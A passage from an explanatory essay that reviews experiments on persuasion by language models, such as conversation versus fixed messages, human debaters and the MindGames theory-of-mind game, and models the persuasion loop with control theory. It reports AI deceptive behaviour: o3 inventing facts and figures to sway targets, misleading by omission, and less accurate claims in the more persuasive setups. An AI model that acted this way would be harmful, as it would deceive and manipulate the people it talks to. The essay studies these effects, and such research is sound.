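| Zhang and colleagues | Four simulated people | The shape of their response | Being for or against |
| Raineri and colleagues | Simulated people on a real network | The whole network | One action and the opinion behind it |
| Wang and colleagues | A simulated occupant | Only that one setting suits them best | Room temperature |
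| Marão Patrício and Jamshidnejad | Ten people | A model fitted to each person | Mood and wish to continue |
| Dezfouli, Nock and Dayan | Players of laboratory games | A model of earlier players | Choices within a game |
| Musaffar and colleagues | Teams of three people | A model of how trust changes | The team's performance |

The controllers that worked without a detailed model all had a good substitute for one. The parent knows in which direction money changes behaviour, the model-free recommender has access to every opinion, and the thermostat can query the occupant directly. Each also measures what it controls, or something very close to it. Only the parent meets any resistance, and overcomes it by offering more money.

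All the controllers with measured results on people used a model. These results show that it is possible to model people well enough to influence them, but not that simple feedback would have failed. Results from Dezfouli, Nock and Dayan's adversary also suggest that the model need not be of the particular person, since the adversary had learned from other players and adapted to the current player's choices.

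None of these controllers was designed to bring a person to a chosen belief by talking to them. Their inputs were sums of money, puzzle levels, temperatures, payouts or positions on a scale, so the controller could compare every option or just increase the input. The quantities they controlled were also narrow. For example, someone can keep solving chess puzzles because the next one is at the right level, without changing their mind about anything.

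## Does answering a person turn by turn persuade more than a fixed message?

A leaflet about the tram line gives every resident the same arguments, while a canvasser can respond to what each resident says. If reading replies and adjusting to them helps a persuader, the canvasser should change more minds than the leaflet. Researchers can now test this on thousands of people, because a large language model, the kind of program behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, can both write the leaflet and hold the conversation.

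The feedback account would be harder to defend if conversation persuaded people no more than a fixed text. Any advantage for conversation might come from feedback, but it might also come from the extra time and arguments a conversation involves.

### A large experiment in which conversation won

Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025), in *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, ran three experiments in the UK with a total of 76,977 participants, according to the abstract in *Science*. Each participant rated their agreement with a political opinion from 0 to 100, talked by text to one of 19 language models, and then rated their agreement again. The model had instructions to move the participant toward a stance chosen in advance, on one of 707 issues. Participants had to stay for at least two turns and could stay for up to ten. On average they stayed for seven turns and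 nine minutes, although they would have been paid the same for leaving after two turns.

In two of the experiments, other participants instead read a 200-word persuasive message written by the same model that held the conversations. With GPT-4o, conversations moved opinions 2.94 points (41%) more than messages did. With GPT-4.5, a larger model, the difference was 3.60 points (52%). These figures imply that the messages moved opinions by about 7 points and the conversations by about 10. Part of the effect of talking to GPT-4o lasted at least a month.

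The researchers also measured what a persuader gains from knowing about the listener beforehand. Some models received the participant's first rating and a written explanation of it. In other versions, the training data or the system that chose the model's replies also included details such as age, education and party. Across all versions, this personalisation added 0.43 points, and no single version added more than one point. Personalisation may have added little because the participants' replies gave the models the same information. Or much the same arguments may work on most people, in which case those replies would add little too.

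Another part of the study combined feedback with a forecast. Hackenburg and colleagues used 56,283 earlier conversations to train a reward model, which predicted from the dialogue so far how persuasive each possible next reply would be. At every turn the language model drafted at least 12 replies (20 in the last experiment), and the participant saw only the one with the highest predicted persuasiveness. The study used one reward model for all participants, whereas the chess robot's controller had a separate model of each person.

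Choosing replies in this way added 2.32 points for open-source models that the researchers had trained only for ordinary conversation. For models that companies such as OpenAI had already refined, it added 0.63 points on average. Hackenburg and colleagues suggest that the refined models write such similar drafts that the reward model has little to choose between. For those models, predicting the effect of each reply added much less than holding a conversation did. Even the larger gain may not come from fitting replies to the listener, since some drafts may persuade almost anyone. A reward model that ignored the participant's side of the dialogue would have helped separate these explanations, but the study did not include one.

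The models also followed one of eight strategies, assigned at random. The most persuasive was to provide plenty of facts and evidence, which beat a bare instruction to be as persuasive as possible by 2.29 points. Deep canvassing, in which the persuader asks about the other person's views and listens before arguing, did worse than the bare instruction. This result fits poorly with the feedback account, because deep canvassing relies on replies more than most strategies do. But conversations had at most ten turns, so a model that spent several of them listening had fewer left to make its case.

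The researchers then counted the checkable factual claims in each conversation. Across the eight strategies, each additional claim was associated with about 0.30 points more persuasion. Differences in the number of claims explained 44% of the variation in persuasive effect across all conditions. The reward model also increased the number of claims in the open-source models' conversations by 1.15. At 0.30 points each, those claims would account for only about 0.35 of the 2.32 points of persuasion the reward model added, so it must also have been selecting for something else.

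Most of the claims were accurate, but the more persuasive set-ups tended to be less so. When the newer version of GPT-4o was told to use facts, 62% of its claims were accurate, compared with 78% under the other strategies. False claims did not seem to cause the added persuasion, because telling a model to make up facts did not make it more persuasive. David Rand, one of the study's senior authors, warned in AIhub's *AI chatbots can effectively sway voters in either direction* (2026) that accurate claims can also mislead by what they leave out. The measured shift in opinion therefore includes both fair persuasion and misinformation.

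### Experiments with no clear winner

Argyle, Busby and colleagues (2025), in *Testing theories of political persuasion using AI*, found no such advantage for conversation. They ran two experiments in the United States, one on immigration with 1,862 people and one on teachers' political views in the classroom with 1,819. GPT-4 argued against each participant's existing opinion in one of four ways:

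- a single generic message
- a single message tailored to the participant's traits and beliefs
- a six-turn conversation in which the model argued its case
- a six-turn motivational interview, a technique from therapy in which the interviewer offers no arguments and helps people find their own reasons to change

Argyle and colleagues expected persuasion to increase in that order. Instead, the generic message, the tailored message and the argued conversation all had about the same effect. The interview was often the weakest, and on immigration it had no significant effect. The successful treatments moved opinions by roughly 2.5 to 4 points.

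A motivational interview is almost pure feedback, because every message responds to the person and none adds new information. If conversation persuaded people mainly by responding to them, the interview should have done well. However, six turns with a chatbot may be too few for the method to work, since therapists who use it have more time.

The two studies conflict less than they seem to. Argyle and colleagues calculated that they could reliably detect differences of more than about 1.5 points between treatments. If conversation were 41% more persuasive than a message that moved people by 2.5 to 4 points, the difference would be only 1.0 to 1.6 points, and the experiments would probably have missed it. Their conversations were also short, a few minutes at most.

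Walter (2025), in *Using AI Persuasion to Reduce Political Polarization*, matched the arguments more carefully. The experiment, run at ZEW, a German economic research centre, recruited Americans who were for or against reducing immigration. It aimed to move each of them toward the middle of a seven-point scale, so the persuader had an explicit set point. One group of 287 people chatted with GPT-4o. Another 283 chatted with a fellow participant, who would earn a dollar for persuading them. The remaining 277 read a list of arguments. The human persuaders could draw on the same list, word for word, and GPT-4o had the same arguments.

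Average opinions moved toward the middle in all three groups. They moved furthest among the readers and least among those who talked to a person, but the differences between the groups were small enough to be due to chance. People who had talked to the AI enjoyed the experience more and felt that it had addressed their individual concerns better. Its corrections seem to have addressed the right concerns, but they didn't measurably increase persuasion. Once Walter took learning and trust into account, neither enjoyment nor the sense of being heard predicted who would change their mind.

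One of Walter's findings seems to contradict the benefit of extra information. Within the AI chats, each additional argument was associated with slightly less movement toward the middle. Walter suggests that the chatbot argued too much and added little that was new. But a feedback loop could produce the same pattern even if every argument helped, because a chatbot that reads replies will keep arguing with people who still disagree and can stop early with people who now agree. A thermostat likewise runs the heater longest on the coldest days, so longer heating can be associated with colder rooms even though the heater warms them.

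In a Hebrew-language study, *Can (A)I Change Your Mind?*, Havin and Kleinman (2025) asked 200 people five yes-or-no policy questions, such as whether to tax fatty foods. Participants then either read a short paragraph on each question or discussed all five on Telegram. Half had a human partner and half had a GPT-4 chatbot, and they knew which. Those with the chatbot changed 18.4% of their answers after reading and 19.2% after talking, while those with a human partner changed 21.2% and 23.6%. None of these differences was significant.

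With only 50 people in each group, the experiment could have missed a modest benefit of conversation. It also had no group that answered the questions twice without reading or discussing anything, so some of the changes may not have been caused by persuasion. Havin and Kleinman point out that they did not control how many arguments came up in the discussions.

Alavi, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Games That Teach, Chats That Convince*, did control the content when they compared an essay, a chatbot and a text-based adventure game that made the case for recycling or public transport. All three contained the same five arguments, each with a supporting fact, and the chatbot kept track of which facts it had yet to mention. Afterwards, 79% of those who had chatted said the topic had become more important to them, compared with 29% of the readers and 14% of the players. The formats did not differ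 significantly in their effect on people's intention to act or their belief that acting would help.

Only 43 people took part, and they judged for themselves whether their views had changed. The chats lasted almost ten minutes on average, probably longer than the essay took to read. But length alone cannot explain the result, because the game's players received more than three times as many words as the chatbot's users and were persuaded least.

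A review of earlier studies does not settle the question. In *A Meta-Analysis of the Persuasive Power of Large Language Models*, Hölbling, Maier and Feuerriegel (2025) combined 12 results from seven studies and found that AI and human persuaders were equally persuasive on average. Compared with people, AI did slightly worse in single messages than in conversations, but the difference was not significant. It became large and significant when the analysis also accounted for the topic and the model. However, that analysis fitted six parameters to only 12 results, and the researchers caution that it may have fitted noise.

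Even a much bigger review of this kind would not show whether conversation persuades more than a fixed text, because it measures how much AI and people differ in persuasiveness. If they were equally persuasive and conversation doubled the persuasiveness of both, the difference would still be zero.

### What else a conversation brings

A nine-minute conversation keeps someone thinking about the subject for much longer than a 200-word message, which takes about a minute to read. The person also has to keep paying attention in order to answer, and usually hears more arguments. These differences could change minds even if the AI's messages ignored what the person said. The experiments accounted for them to different degrees.

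| Experiment | Fixed message | Conversation | Same arguments in both? | Lead of conversation with AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hackenburg and colleagues | 200 words | Seven turns on average | Not matched | 2.94 and 3.60 points |
| Argyle and colleagues | One generic or tailored message | Six turns | Similar main points | None detected |
| Walter | A list of ten arguments | A chat drawing on the same list | Yes, but a typical chat used four | None detected |
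| Havin and Kleinman | A paragraph per question | An open discussion | Not matched | None detected |
| Alavi and colleagues | An essay | A chat covering the same five facts | Yes | Only in how important the topic seemed |

The experiment that most clearly favored conversation also allowed the conversation to supply more information than the fixed message. In Walter's experiment, the fixed message contained more, since readers received the whole list of arguments and a typical AI chat covered less than half of it. The chat still did about as well as the list. Responding to people may have made up for the missing arguments, or the extra arguments on the list may have added little.

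The number of claims can be used to estimate roughly how much of the lead of conversations over fixed messages is due to information. At 0.30 points per claim, a conversation would need about 10 to 12 more claims than the fixed message to produce a lead of 2.94 to 3.60 points, but the average conversation in the 2025 study contained only 5.6. At that rate, extra claims would explain only part of the lead, and feedback or attention could explain the rest. However, this calculation assumes that the tenth claim persuades as much as the first, and later experiments suggest that it does not.

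### Holding the AI to human speed

Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, varied how much the AI could write while still letting it answer every reply. This was part of a larger contest between AI and people, with 18,978 conversations and 6,923 British participants. Participants did not know whether they were talking to a person or an AI. In three of the four studies, the persuader argued for a position on one of ten policy issues, and the AI models had instructions to rely on information. The researchers compared each change of opinion with the change after a chat unrelated to politics.

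| Persuader | Change in opinion | Lead of unrestricted AI |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary members of the public | 4.7 points | 8.2 points |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Best performers in a persuasion tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| The same debaters after coaching | 9.7 | 4.1 |
| AI held to human length and speed | About 9.7 | 4.2 |

All 56 debaters had reached at least the semifinals of a major international competition, and four were world champions. The debaters chose the issues, spent about eight paid hours preparing, and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. The tournament's best performers came from a field of 1,154 members of the public. No individual in the studies of the public, the tournament's best performers or the debaters reliably did better than the AI.

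Before the second study, 43 of the debaters returned for two four-hour coaching sessions. They could practise against the AI, see which of their own conversations had worked, and look up what the AI would have said at any point in those conversations. The coaching partly taught correction, since it showed them another possible response to a reply they had already faced. Afterwards they wrote longer messages and made 54% more factual claims, but their persuasive effect rose by only one point, which may have been due to chance.

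Restricting the AI made much more difference. In the first study, the debaters wrote about 54 words per message and took about 95 seconds over each, while the AI wrote 294 words and answered in less than a second. Hackenburg and colleagues (2026) therefore made some of the AI models write about 55 words and take about 92 seconds per message. The restricted AI did no better than the coached debaters, with an estimated difference of 0.0 points and a margin of error of about 1.7 points.

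Conversations averaged 6.4 turns with the restricted AI and 6.5 with the unrestricted one, so both had almost the same number of replies to read and chances to correct. The restricted AI still moved opinions 4.2 points less, so the number of corrections cannot explain the difference. However, the restriction changed two things at once, making the AI's messages both shorter and slower.

The researchers used feedback themselves to get the length right. When they told the models how many words to write, some regularly wrote too much and others too little. They did not try to model why. Each day, they compared a model's average so far with the debaters' average and set a new target that would make up the difference by the end of the study:

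new target = (debaters' average − share collected × model's average so far) / share still to come

If the debaters averaged 51 words and a model had averaged 60 over the first 40% of its conversations, its next target would be (51 − 0.4 × 60)/0.6, or 45 words. Like integral action, the rule responds to accumulated past errors, so it could bring the model's average close to the debaters' even if no one could predict how the model would follow an instruction. It controlled only message length, which is far easier to measure than a belief.

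### The amount of input and the quality of correction

The restriction cut the AI's factual claims from about 37 per conversation to about 12. Participants rated the restricted AI almost 12 points lower out of 100 on both the strength of its arguments and how much they had learned from it. Their rating of how understood they felt fell by only 6.8 points. If the AI's advantage had come mainly from responding well to each person, one might expect this rating to have fallen the most.

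Across 13 groups of human and AI persuaders, those that made more claims also tended to persuade more. The number of claims accounted for 89% of the variation in persuasive effect between groups when measured on a logarithmic scale, where every doubling counts as an equal step. After adjusting for the number of claims, the difference between AI and people was no longer significant. The total number of claims predicted persuasion better than either the number of words or the number of accurate claims. Participants were almost unable to tell when a persuader was using false claims.

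A logarithmic relationship means that early claims matter much more than later ones. The AI's persuasive effect fell by 4.2 points when its claims fell from 37 to 12, which is about 2.6 points per doubling. At that rate, a conversation would need 2.2 to 2.6 times as many claims as a fixed message to produce the 2.94 to 3.60 point advantage found in the 2025 study. A nine-minute exchange could easily contain that many more claims than a 200-word message, so information alone might account for the whole advantage. Hackenburg and colleagues counted the claims in their conversations but not in the fixed messages, so we don't know whether it did.

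The debaters are evidence that persuasion depends on more than the number of claims. Coaching raised their claims by about 1.6 per conversation, or 54%, which implies a total of between four and five. The restricted AI made about 12 and was no more persuasive. In an analysis that included the restricted AI, people were 1.4 points more persuasive than AI at the same number of claims, although this difference fell just short of significance. The debaters may have chosen better arguments overall, or they may have been better at using feedback to pick the argument a particular listener needed.

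Other evidence from the human persuaders gives feedback less support. In 71% of their conversations, they reported relying more on stories, their partner's values, or questions and careful listening than on facts. These conversations were no more persuasive than the ones that relied on facts. The persuaders chose their own approach, so those who listened may have had partners who were harder to persuade, but the result is consistent with the poor results of deep canvassing and motivational interviewing.

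Giving a large amount of information can also replace feedback. The canvasser in the earlier example had room for only one answer, and so had to find out which of eight worries the resident had. A persuader who can answer all eight in a single message does not need to find out which one applies. Similarly, Hackenburg and colleagues (2026) suggest, as one possible explanation of their results, that making more claims raises the chance that a listener will hear an argument that suits them. They also suggest that each claim may add a little persuasion, or that people may take a long list of arguments as a sign of a strong case. They cannot distinguish between these explanations with their data.

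The last of the four studies tested behaviour as well as opinion. Participants received a £1 bonus and could give any part of it to Save the Children. Those who talked with a professional canvasser gave 6.6 pence more than participants who had chatted about something else, and those who talked with the AI gave 21.3 pence more. The AI had instructions to explain what a donation would achieve in practice. Participants who donated lost money, which partly answers Narayanan and Kapoor's objection that persuasion is easy when the listener loses nothing by agreeing. But a pound that the researchers had just given them is a small loss, and giving it to charity is not against a person's interests in the way that paying a swindler is.

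The 2026 study is stronger evidence about the amount of input than about feedback. The AI lost much of its lead when it could say less, but even the restricted version answered every reply, so the study did not test what the AI would lose if it stopped responding to the listener. With less than a fifth of the words per message and a third of the claims, the restricted version still had about 70% of the unrestricted AI's effect. Feedback could be responsible for much of that remaining effect, or for almost none of it if the first dozen claims produce most of the persuasion.

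### Sending one person the messages written for another

To isolate feedback, an experiment would have to stop the AI's messages from responding to the listener and keep everything else the same. One group would talk to the AI as usual. The researchers would pair each of them with someone in a second group who started with a similar opinion on the same issue. The second person would also type replies, but would receive the messages the AI had written for the first, in the same order and at the same pace. Psychologists call this design a yoked control.

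Both people would then read the same words over the same number of turns, and both would have to pay enough attention to write answers. Only one would receive messages that responded to what they had written. If that person changed their mind more, feedback would account for the difference. If both changed their minds equally, the advantage of conversation would have to come from its content, its length or the effort of taking part.

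People would notice that the swapped messages do not answer what they said. A resident who complains about noise and receives a message that begins "You're right to worry about rent" will think the other side is not listening, and may get annoyed and stop reading. The researchers would then mistake the effect of seeming rude for a benefit of feedback. They could reduce this problem by letting the AI write a new opening sentence that acknowledges each reply, while still taking its arguments from the other person's conversation. Comparing this version with a complete swap would show how much of the benefit comes from seeming to listen and how much from choosing the right argument.

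A simpler version would have people read both sides of someone else's whole conversation. The messages would not seem rude, because they would plainly be meant for somebody else. But readers can skim and do not have to write anything, so this version would not hold attention constant.

None of the experiments described above swapped messages between people. Walter's and Alavi and colleagues' experiments come closest, because they used the same arguments for the people who read and the people who talked. Neither matched the wording or the time, and Walter's also did not match how many of the arguments people saw.

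The experiment would also have to be large. The restricted AI held 1,396 conversations, yet the estimate of how far it fell behind the unrestricted AI had a margin of error of about ±1.4 points. If feedback adds only a point or so, an experiment with groups of that size might not detect it.

The swap would be worth running with both short and long messages. If a long message works by covering every likely objection, the swap should make little difference when the AI writes 300 words at a time. With only 50 words, the AI has to choose which objection to answer, and a message written for somebody else will more often answer the wrong one. Feedback should therefore matter most to persuaders who can say little in each turn, which is usually the case for doorstep canvassers.

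## Can a persuader succeed without working out what the person believes and wants?

To pick the right objection to answer, a persuader needs some idea of what the resident believes and wants. Ordinary persuasion experiments cannot show whether a persuader has worked this out, because a good general argument may persuade almost anyone. A better test needs a listener who is not persuaded by general arguments.

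In psychology, "theory of mind" is the ability to attribute beliefs and wants to others and use them to explain or predict what they do. The usual tests involve predicting what a character in a story will do next. *Large Language Models Persuade Without Planning Theory of Mind* (Moore, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) tested planning theory of mind, which means using an understanding of someone's mind to plan how to change their behaviour. In its game, MindGames, the persuader was either a person or o3, a reasoning model OpenAI released in April 2025.

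### A game of selective disclosure

The persuader tries to get a listener, called the target, to choose one of three proposals. Each proposal raises, lowers or does not affect each of three things, such as AI safety, the speed of AI development and public trust in AI. The persuader knows all nine effects, but the target knows only five. The target likes, dislikes or is indifferent to each of the three things, and chooses the proposal that looks best given what it knows so far.

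Suppose that the persuader wants proposal A, and that the target likes safety, speed and trust. At first the target knows of only one effect that matters, that C speeds up development. It does not know that A and B also speed up development, that B raises public trust, or that C reduces safety. If each gain counts as one point and each loss as minus one, the proposals look like this to the target:

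| What the target knows | A | B | C | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| At the start | 0 | 0 | 1 | C |
| Also that A speeds up development and C reduces safety | 1 | 0 | 0 | A |
| Everything | 1 | 2 | 0 | B |

The persuader wins by revealing two facts and withholding the two about B. Revealing everything loses the game, because B is the best proposal for this target. A winning persuader therefore misleads the target by omission, even if every statement is true.

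Which facts the persuader should reveal depends on the target's values. If this target disliked fast development, they would like A less after learning that A speeds it up. In control terms, the persuader doesn't know the sign of the gain. Moore and colleagues calculated that a persuader who reveals facts at random wins at most about 7.5% of games.

In the "revealed" version of the game, the persuader can see what the target knows and values, and can win with a single well-chosen message. In the "hidden" version, the persuader has to find this out by talking to the target.

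### A bot, people playing a role, and people with their own views

In the first experiment, the target was a bot that applied the scoring rule exactly. It believed every fact it heard and answered questions truthfully, but never volunteered information. Flattery and rhetoric had no effect on it. The 124 human persuaders came from an earlier study by the same group.

The second experiment replaced the bot with people who played a role. Each was given a set of values and earned a dollar for every game in which they made the best choice by those values. In the third experiment, the targets had their own values, which the researchers estimated from a survey. The second experiment had 152 participants and the third had 79, some as persuaders and others as targets. Nobody knew whether they were talking to a person or to o3.

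| Target | Persuader | Wins, hidden | Wins, revealed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bot | People | 29% of 202 games | 22% of 199 |
| Bot | o3 | 6% of about 200 | 65% of about 200 |
| People playing a role | People | 34% of 44 | 35% of 62 |
| People playing a role | o3 | 51% of 43 | 66% of 35 |
| People with their own values | People | 37% of 57 | 54% of 48 |
| People with their own values | o3 | 43% of 23 | 94% of 18 |

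Against the bot, o3 did no better than chance when the target's mind was hidden, and people did significantly better than o3. When the target's mind was revealed, o3 did significantly better than people.

o3 had the higher success rate with human targets throughout, but its lead was statistically significant only in the revealed version. The abstract of an earlier version of *Large Language Models Persuade Without Planning Theory of Mind* stated more broadly that language models outperformed people "across all conditions".

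The figures for human targets come from small samples, partly because the researchers dropped every game in which the target's first choice did not fit the target's values. This removed about half of the completed games in the second experiment and 60% in the third. The 94% in the table is 17 wins out of 18. When the researchers included the dropped games, o3's lead in the third experiment became significant in the hidden version too, but some of the targets in those games may have favoured the persuader's proposal from the start.

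### How o3 won people over

In the hidden games with human targets, o3 rarely asked what the target knew or wanted. It averaged 0.4 such questions per game with role-playing targets and 0.6 with people who had their own values, while human persuaders averaged 1.6 and 1.3. o3 also revealed about twice as many facts as the human persuaders did.

People often mention what they care about without being asked, so o3 may have learned something about its targets anyway. But if it did, it rarely used that to pick the right facts. Moore and colleagues worked out what the bot would have chosen after hearing the same facts as each human target. With those choices, o3 would have won 2% of the hidden role-playing games instead of 51%, and human persuaders would have won 2% instead of 34%.

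Some of the difference comes from how targets handled two proposals that looked equally good. The bot kept its earlier choice, whereas a person could switch to please the persuader. Such a switch doesn't make the target worse off, and role-playing targets almost never chose a proposal that was worse for them than the bot's choice. These wins are therefore little evidence of whether o3 could get people to act against their own interests.

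o3 also used material from outside the game. In one conversation about ocean energy, it told the target that turbines would turn slowly inside smooth shrouds and that 2% of revenue would go to the local town. The game specified only whether each proposal would raise or lower energy production, the health of the sea and coastal incomes, so o3 had invented these details. The target came round to o3's proposal. This fits the definition of manipulation better than most results on persuasion do, although the researchers did not measure how often o3 invented things or whether that was what persuaded people.

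Moore and colleagues suggest that o3 may have succeeded by flooding people with information. Their data give this only limited support. In the role-playing experiment, o3 kept its lead after they adjusted for message length and the number of different facts each persuader revealed. But that count covers only the nine facts in the game, so it excludes invented details and general arguments.

### Why this is awkward for the feedback account

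Moore and colleagues conclude that a language model can persuade people without planning theory of mind. This conclusion fits the feedback account, but the results are much less favourable to the idea that correction makes up for the missing model.

The bot said what it knew and valued only when asked, so to steer it reliably, a persuader had to ask and use the answer to choose the next fact. People asked 6.1 questions per hidden game and revealed 2.5 facts. o3 asked 4.7 questions and revealed 5.3 facts, often before it knew which ones would help.

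In one published game, o3 opened by praising proposal A for speeding up AI development and raising public trust. It did not ask about the bot's values until its fourth message, and then learned that the bot disliked both effects. In response, o3 argued that faster progress would bring regulation sooner, and later it invented numbers for the size of each effect. But it had already told the bot the facts that counted against A and could not take them back.

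*Do Large Language Models Have a Planning Theory of Mind?* (Moore, Cooper and colleagues, 2025), an earlier study by the same group, tracked success from turn to turn. No human persuader had succeeded after one message, but 20% had by the third and 29% by the eighth. The language models, including OpenAI's o1-preview, succeeded about equally often whether they could send one message or eight. Extra turns therefore helped the human persuaders, as they should help a feedback controller, but not the models.

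The earlier study also suggests that o1-preview could use feedback but did not seek it on its own. When the researchers made it choose at each turn between asking a question and revealing a fact, it won 80% of 20 hidden games, up from about 20%. A hint suggesting that it ask about preferences did not help. Adaptive controllers that vary their inputs too little fail in a similar way.

o3 may have failed for other reasons. Moore and colleagues mention limits on planning and memory, as well as the bot's unnatural manner. Language models also learn mostly from cooperative conversations, and the bot did not cooperate.

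Newer models may do better than those in the 2026 experiments, which tested no language model more recent than o3. Much more capable models have since replaced o3. *Theory of Mind and Persuasion Beyond Conversation* (Slater, Mecattaf and colleagues, 2026) tested six models on 600 tasks that required making characters believe certain things, some true and some false, by moving people and objects between rooms. GPT-5 succeeded in about 80% of the tasks and was the only model to beat the human participants. Language models can therefore now plan what someone will believe. But the characters did whatever the model told them to, and the model did not have to discover any hidden values, so GPT-5's result does not show that it would ask the bot the right questions.

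*Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models* (2026) found that opinions moved slightly further in conversations where the model asked personal questions or tailored its messages. This association was less than a quarter as strong as the one between opinion change and urging people to act. The comparison may exaggerate the effect of urging, since a model may wait to urge people until they are already changing their minds.

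### Knowing people in general

Even if o3 had no good model of the individual and made little use of feedback, it still had a great deal of knowledge about how people in general respond, which is one of the four kinds of knowledge a persuader might have. When a school proposes to take meat off the lunch menu, many parents will worry about protein, cost and choice. A persuader who has read thousands of arguments about such proposals can answer these worries without knowing which parent is asking.

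A persuader can succeed without knowing the individual to the extent that people respond alike. *Persuasion for Good* (2019), a study of conversations about donating to charity, points out that a persuader could ignore individual differences completely if every strategy worked equally well on everyone. It found some signs that strategies work better on some people than on others. Personal questions were associated with more donations from people who scored high on neuroticism, and with fewer from people who put a high value on authority. The dataset was small, and the study warns against reading too much into these patterns.

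Experiments with written messages suggest that differences in what persuades people are often too small, or too hard to exploit, to matter much. The survey *Persuasion with Large Language Models* (2024) describes a political experiment in which messages tailored to as many as nine personal attributes worked no better on average than a well-written general one, although messages matched to people's personalities did better in some other studies. In *Prosocial Persuasion at Scale?* (2026), personalised appeals for donations beat general ones in one study but not in the other, and appeals tailored to the wrong kind of person did worse than general ones in both. A persuader who is unsure about the individual may therefore do better with a general message than with one tailored to a guess about them.

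A language model's general knowledge also has gaps. *Do LLMs Change Their Minds Like Humans?* (2026) compared records of which arguments had changed someone's mind with models' judgements of which ones would. The two agreed only slightly. The models gave too much weight to credibility and to staying on topic, and too little to novelty and emotion.

### Learning from other people's replies

A persuader can also get general knowledge from earlier conversations and combine it with feedback. *DiPS* (Zhang, Das and colleagues, 2026) presents a system that does this in a fictional wildfire, where an AI operator tries to convince residents to evacuate. The system is meant to save lives, so this is persuasion rather than manipulation.

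DiPS has several strategies, which its designers drew from earlier conversations with different kinds of resident. At every turn, it uses the resident's latest replies and how those earlier conversations went to estimate which strategy is most likely to end in agreement. A language model then writes the next message in that style. Like the nearest-precedent rule in Xie and Guo's theorem, DiPS reuses what it learned in similar situations, but its precedents come from other people. It starts with no profile of the resident and does not predict the next reply.

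Zhang and colleagues first tested DiPS on residents played by a language model. It convinced 63% of them, compared with 81% for the same language model without any of the earlier conversations and 78% for a version that could look up examples from those conversations but did not choose a strategy. When people played the residents, DiPS did best, with an average success rate of 79% across the characters, compared with 74% for the plain model and 68% for the version with examples.

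DiPS did only slightly better than the plain model, though, convincing the resident in 44 of 54 conversations compared with 42. The residents were also role-players with no real home at risk.

The researchers then gave the simulated residents firmer reasons for staying and gave DiPS fuller descriptions of its strategies. DiPS succeeded 92% of the time and the plain model 88%. Picking a strategy at random each turn succeeded 78% of the time, while using a strategy meant for a different kind of resident throughout succeeded only 51% of the time. In this simulation, avoiding persistence with the wrong strategy mattered more than finding the best one each turn.

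General knowledge was less useful when people behaved unexpectedly. The three AI operators succeeded between 77% and 84% of the time when the human role-players kept to the expected script, and between 47% and 60% when the role-players made new demands or otherwise departed from it. One character, a van driver stranded with elderly passengers, needed a vehicle. Human operators in an earlier study had convinced this character 93% of the time, but the AI operators did so only 50% of the time, often because they acknowledged the objection and sounded helpful without committing to send anything.

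### What a full profile adds

The results so far suggest that a persuader can often succeed without a model of the individual, though they do not show that such a model would be useless. *Ψ-Bench* (Han, Du and colleagues, 2026) measured how much having one helps by asking ten language models to influence simulated clients in debates, counselling sessions and everyday requests. DeepSeek-v3.2 played each client from a written profile, which included personality and speaking style, and also scored the results on a nine-point scale.

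Giving the ten models the client's profile raised their scores for persuasive effect by an average of 18%, and every model improved. Han and colleagues also gave two of the models either a profile of someone very different from the client or a profile that a small, specially trained model had inferred from the conversation.

| Profile the persuader received | Qwen3-8B | DeepSeek-v3.2 |
|---|---|---|
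| None | 4.05 | 4.47 |
| A very different person's | 3.74 | 4.56 |
| One guessed from the conversation | 4.26 | 5.05 |
| The client's own | 4.80 | 5.30 |

DeepSeek-v3.2 got about 70% as much benefit from a guessed profile as from the real one, and the weaker Qwen3-8B got about 28%. The guesses were rough but seem to have captured some of what mattered, and working from them is close to adaptive control.

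*Think Thrice Before You Speak* (2026) provides some evidence from conversations with real people. Its small persuasion model reasoned explicitly about the listener's mental state before each message. On most measures, judges preferred its messages to those of GPT-5, a much larger model given only general instructions. However, only six volunteers took part, and the judges' ratings of the messages don't measure whether the volunteers changed their minds.

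*Ψ-Bench* probably overstates how much a profile helps with real people. The simulated client acts out its profile, so a persuader who has read it knows exactly what drives the client's replies. No description of a real person is that complete. In the 2025 study by Hackenburg and colleagues, information about real people added very little to persuasion. Han and colleagues compared their simulated clients with the five people the clients were modelled on, over 50 conversations. The average scores were similar, but the correlation between the scores for the person and for the simulated version was only about 0.5.

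## What do noise, delay and fading effects do to the loop?

In the turn-by-turn example, one simple rule brought very different plants to the same target. This example had a controller that could read the output exactly, inputs that took full effect before the next reading, and effects that lasted as long as the controller held the input steady. These conditions are less realistic in conversation, where replies are noisy, arguments may take time to have an effect, and people drift back toward their earlier views once the persuader has gone.

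### Correcting errors that are not there

Suppose that the output is now a resident's support for the tram line on a scale from 0 to 100, and that each reading misses the true value by a random amount. The standard deviation, *s*, describes the typical size of these misses, and its square is the variance. The rule corrects the error it measures, so part of every correction is a response to noise:

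new error = (1 − *gk*) × old error + *gk* × noise

The first part shrinks from turn to turn, as it did without noise, but the second adds a fresh mistake each time. Eventually the two balance. If *V* is the variance of the error at that point, it is the same before and after a turn, so

*V* = (1 − *gk*)²*V* + (*gk*)²*s*²

and solving for *V* gives

*V* = *gk* × *s*²/(2 − *gk*)

With *gk* = 0.5 and *s* = 15, *V* is a third of 225, or 75, and the error has a standard deviation of about 8.7 points, which further turns do not reduce. The resident's support keeps varying around the target because the persuader responds to doubts and enthusiasms that the resident does not have.

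| *gk* | Corrections needed to cut the error to a tenth, without noise | Error that remains in the long run | Typical miss after five corrections, starting 40 points away |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 22 | 3.4 points | 23.8 points |
| 0.2 | 11 | 5.0 | 13.9 |
| 0.5 | 4 | 8.7 | 8.7 |
| 1 | 1 | 15.0 | 15.0 |
| 1.5 | 4 | 26.0 | 26.0 |

A cautious persuader, who reacts little to any one reply, ends up closest to the target if the conversation goes on long enough. But a six-turn conversation allows only about five corrections after the opening message, and with so few, reacting this little leaves the persuader further from the target than reacting more strongly would. The best setting for five corrections is about 0.4, which typically misses the target by 8.1 points.

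A persuader could also react strongly at first and less later. If *gk* is 1 for the first correction, 1/2 for the second, 1/3 for the third and so on, the error after each correction is the average of all the noise so far. After five corrections, its standard deviation is 15/√5, or 6.7 points. But this schedule requires a good estimate of *g*, and a persuader who has almost stopped reacting will be slow to notice when the resident's sister changes the resident's mind.

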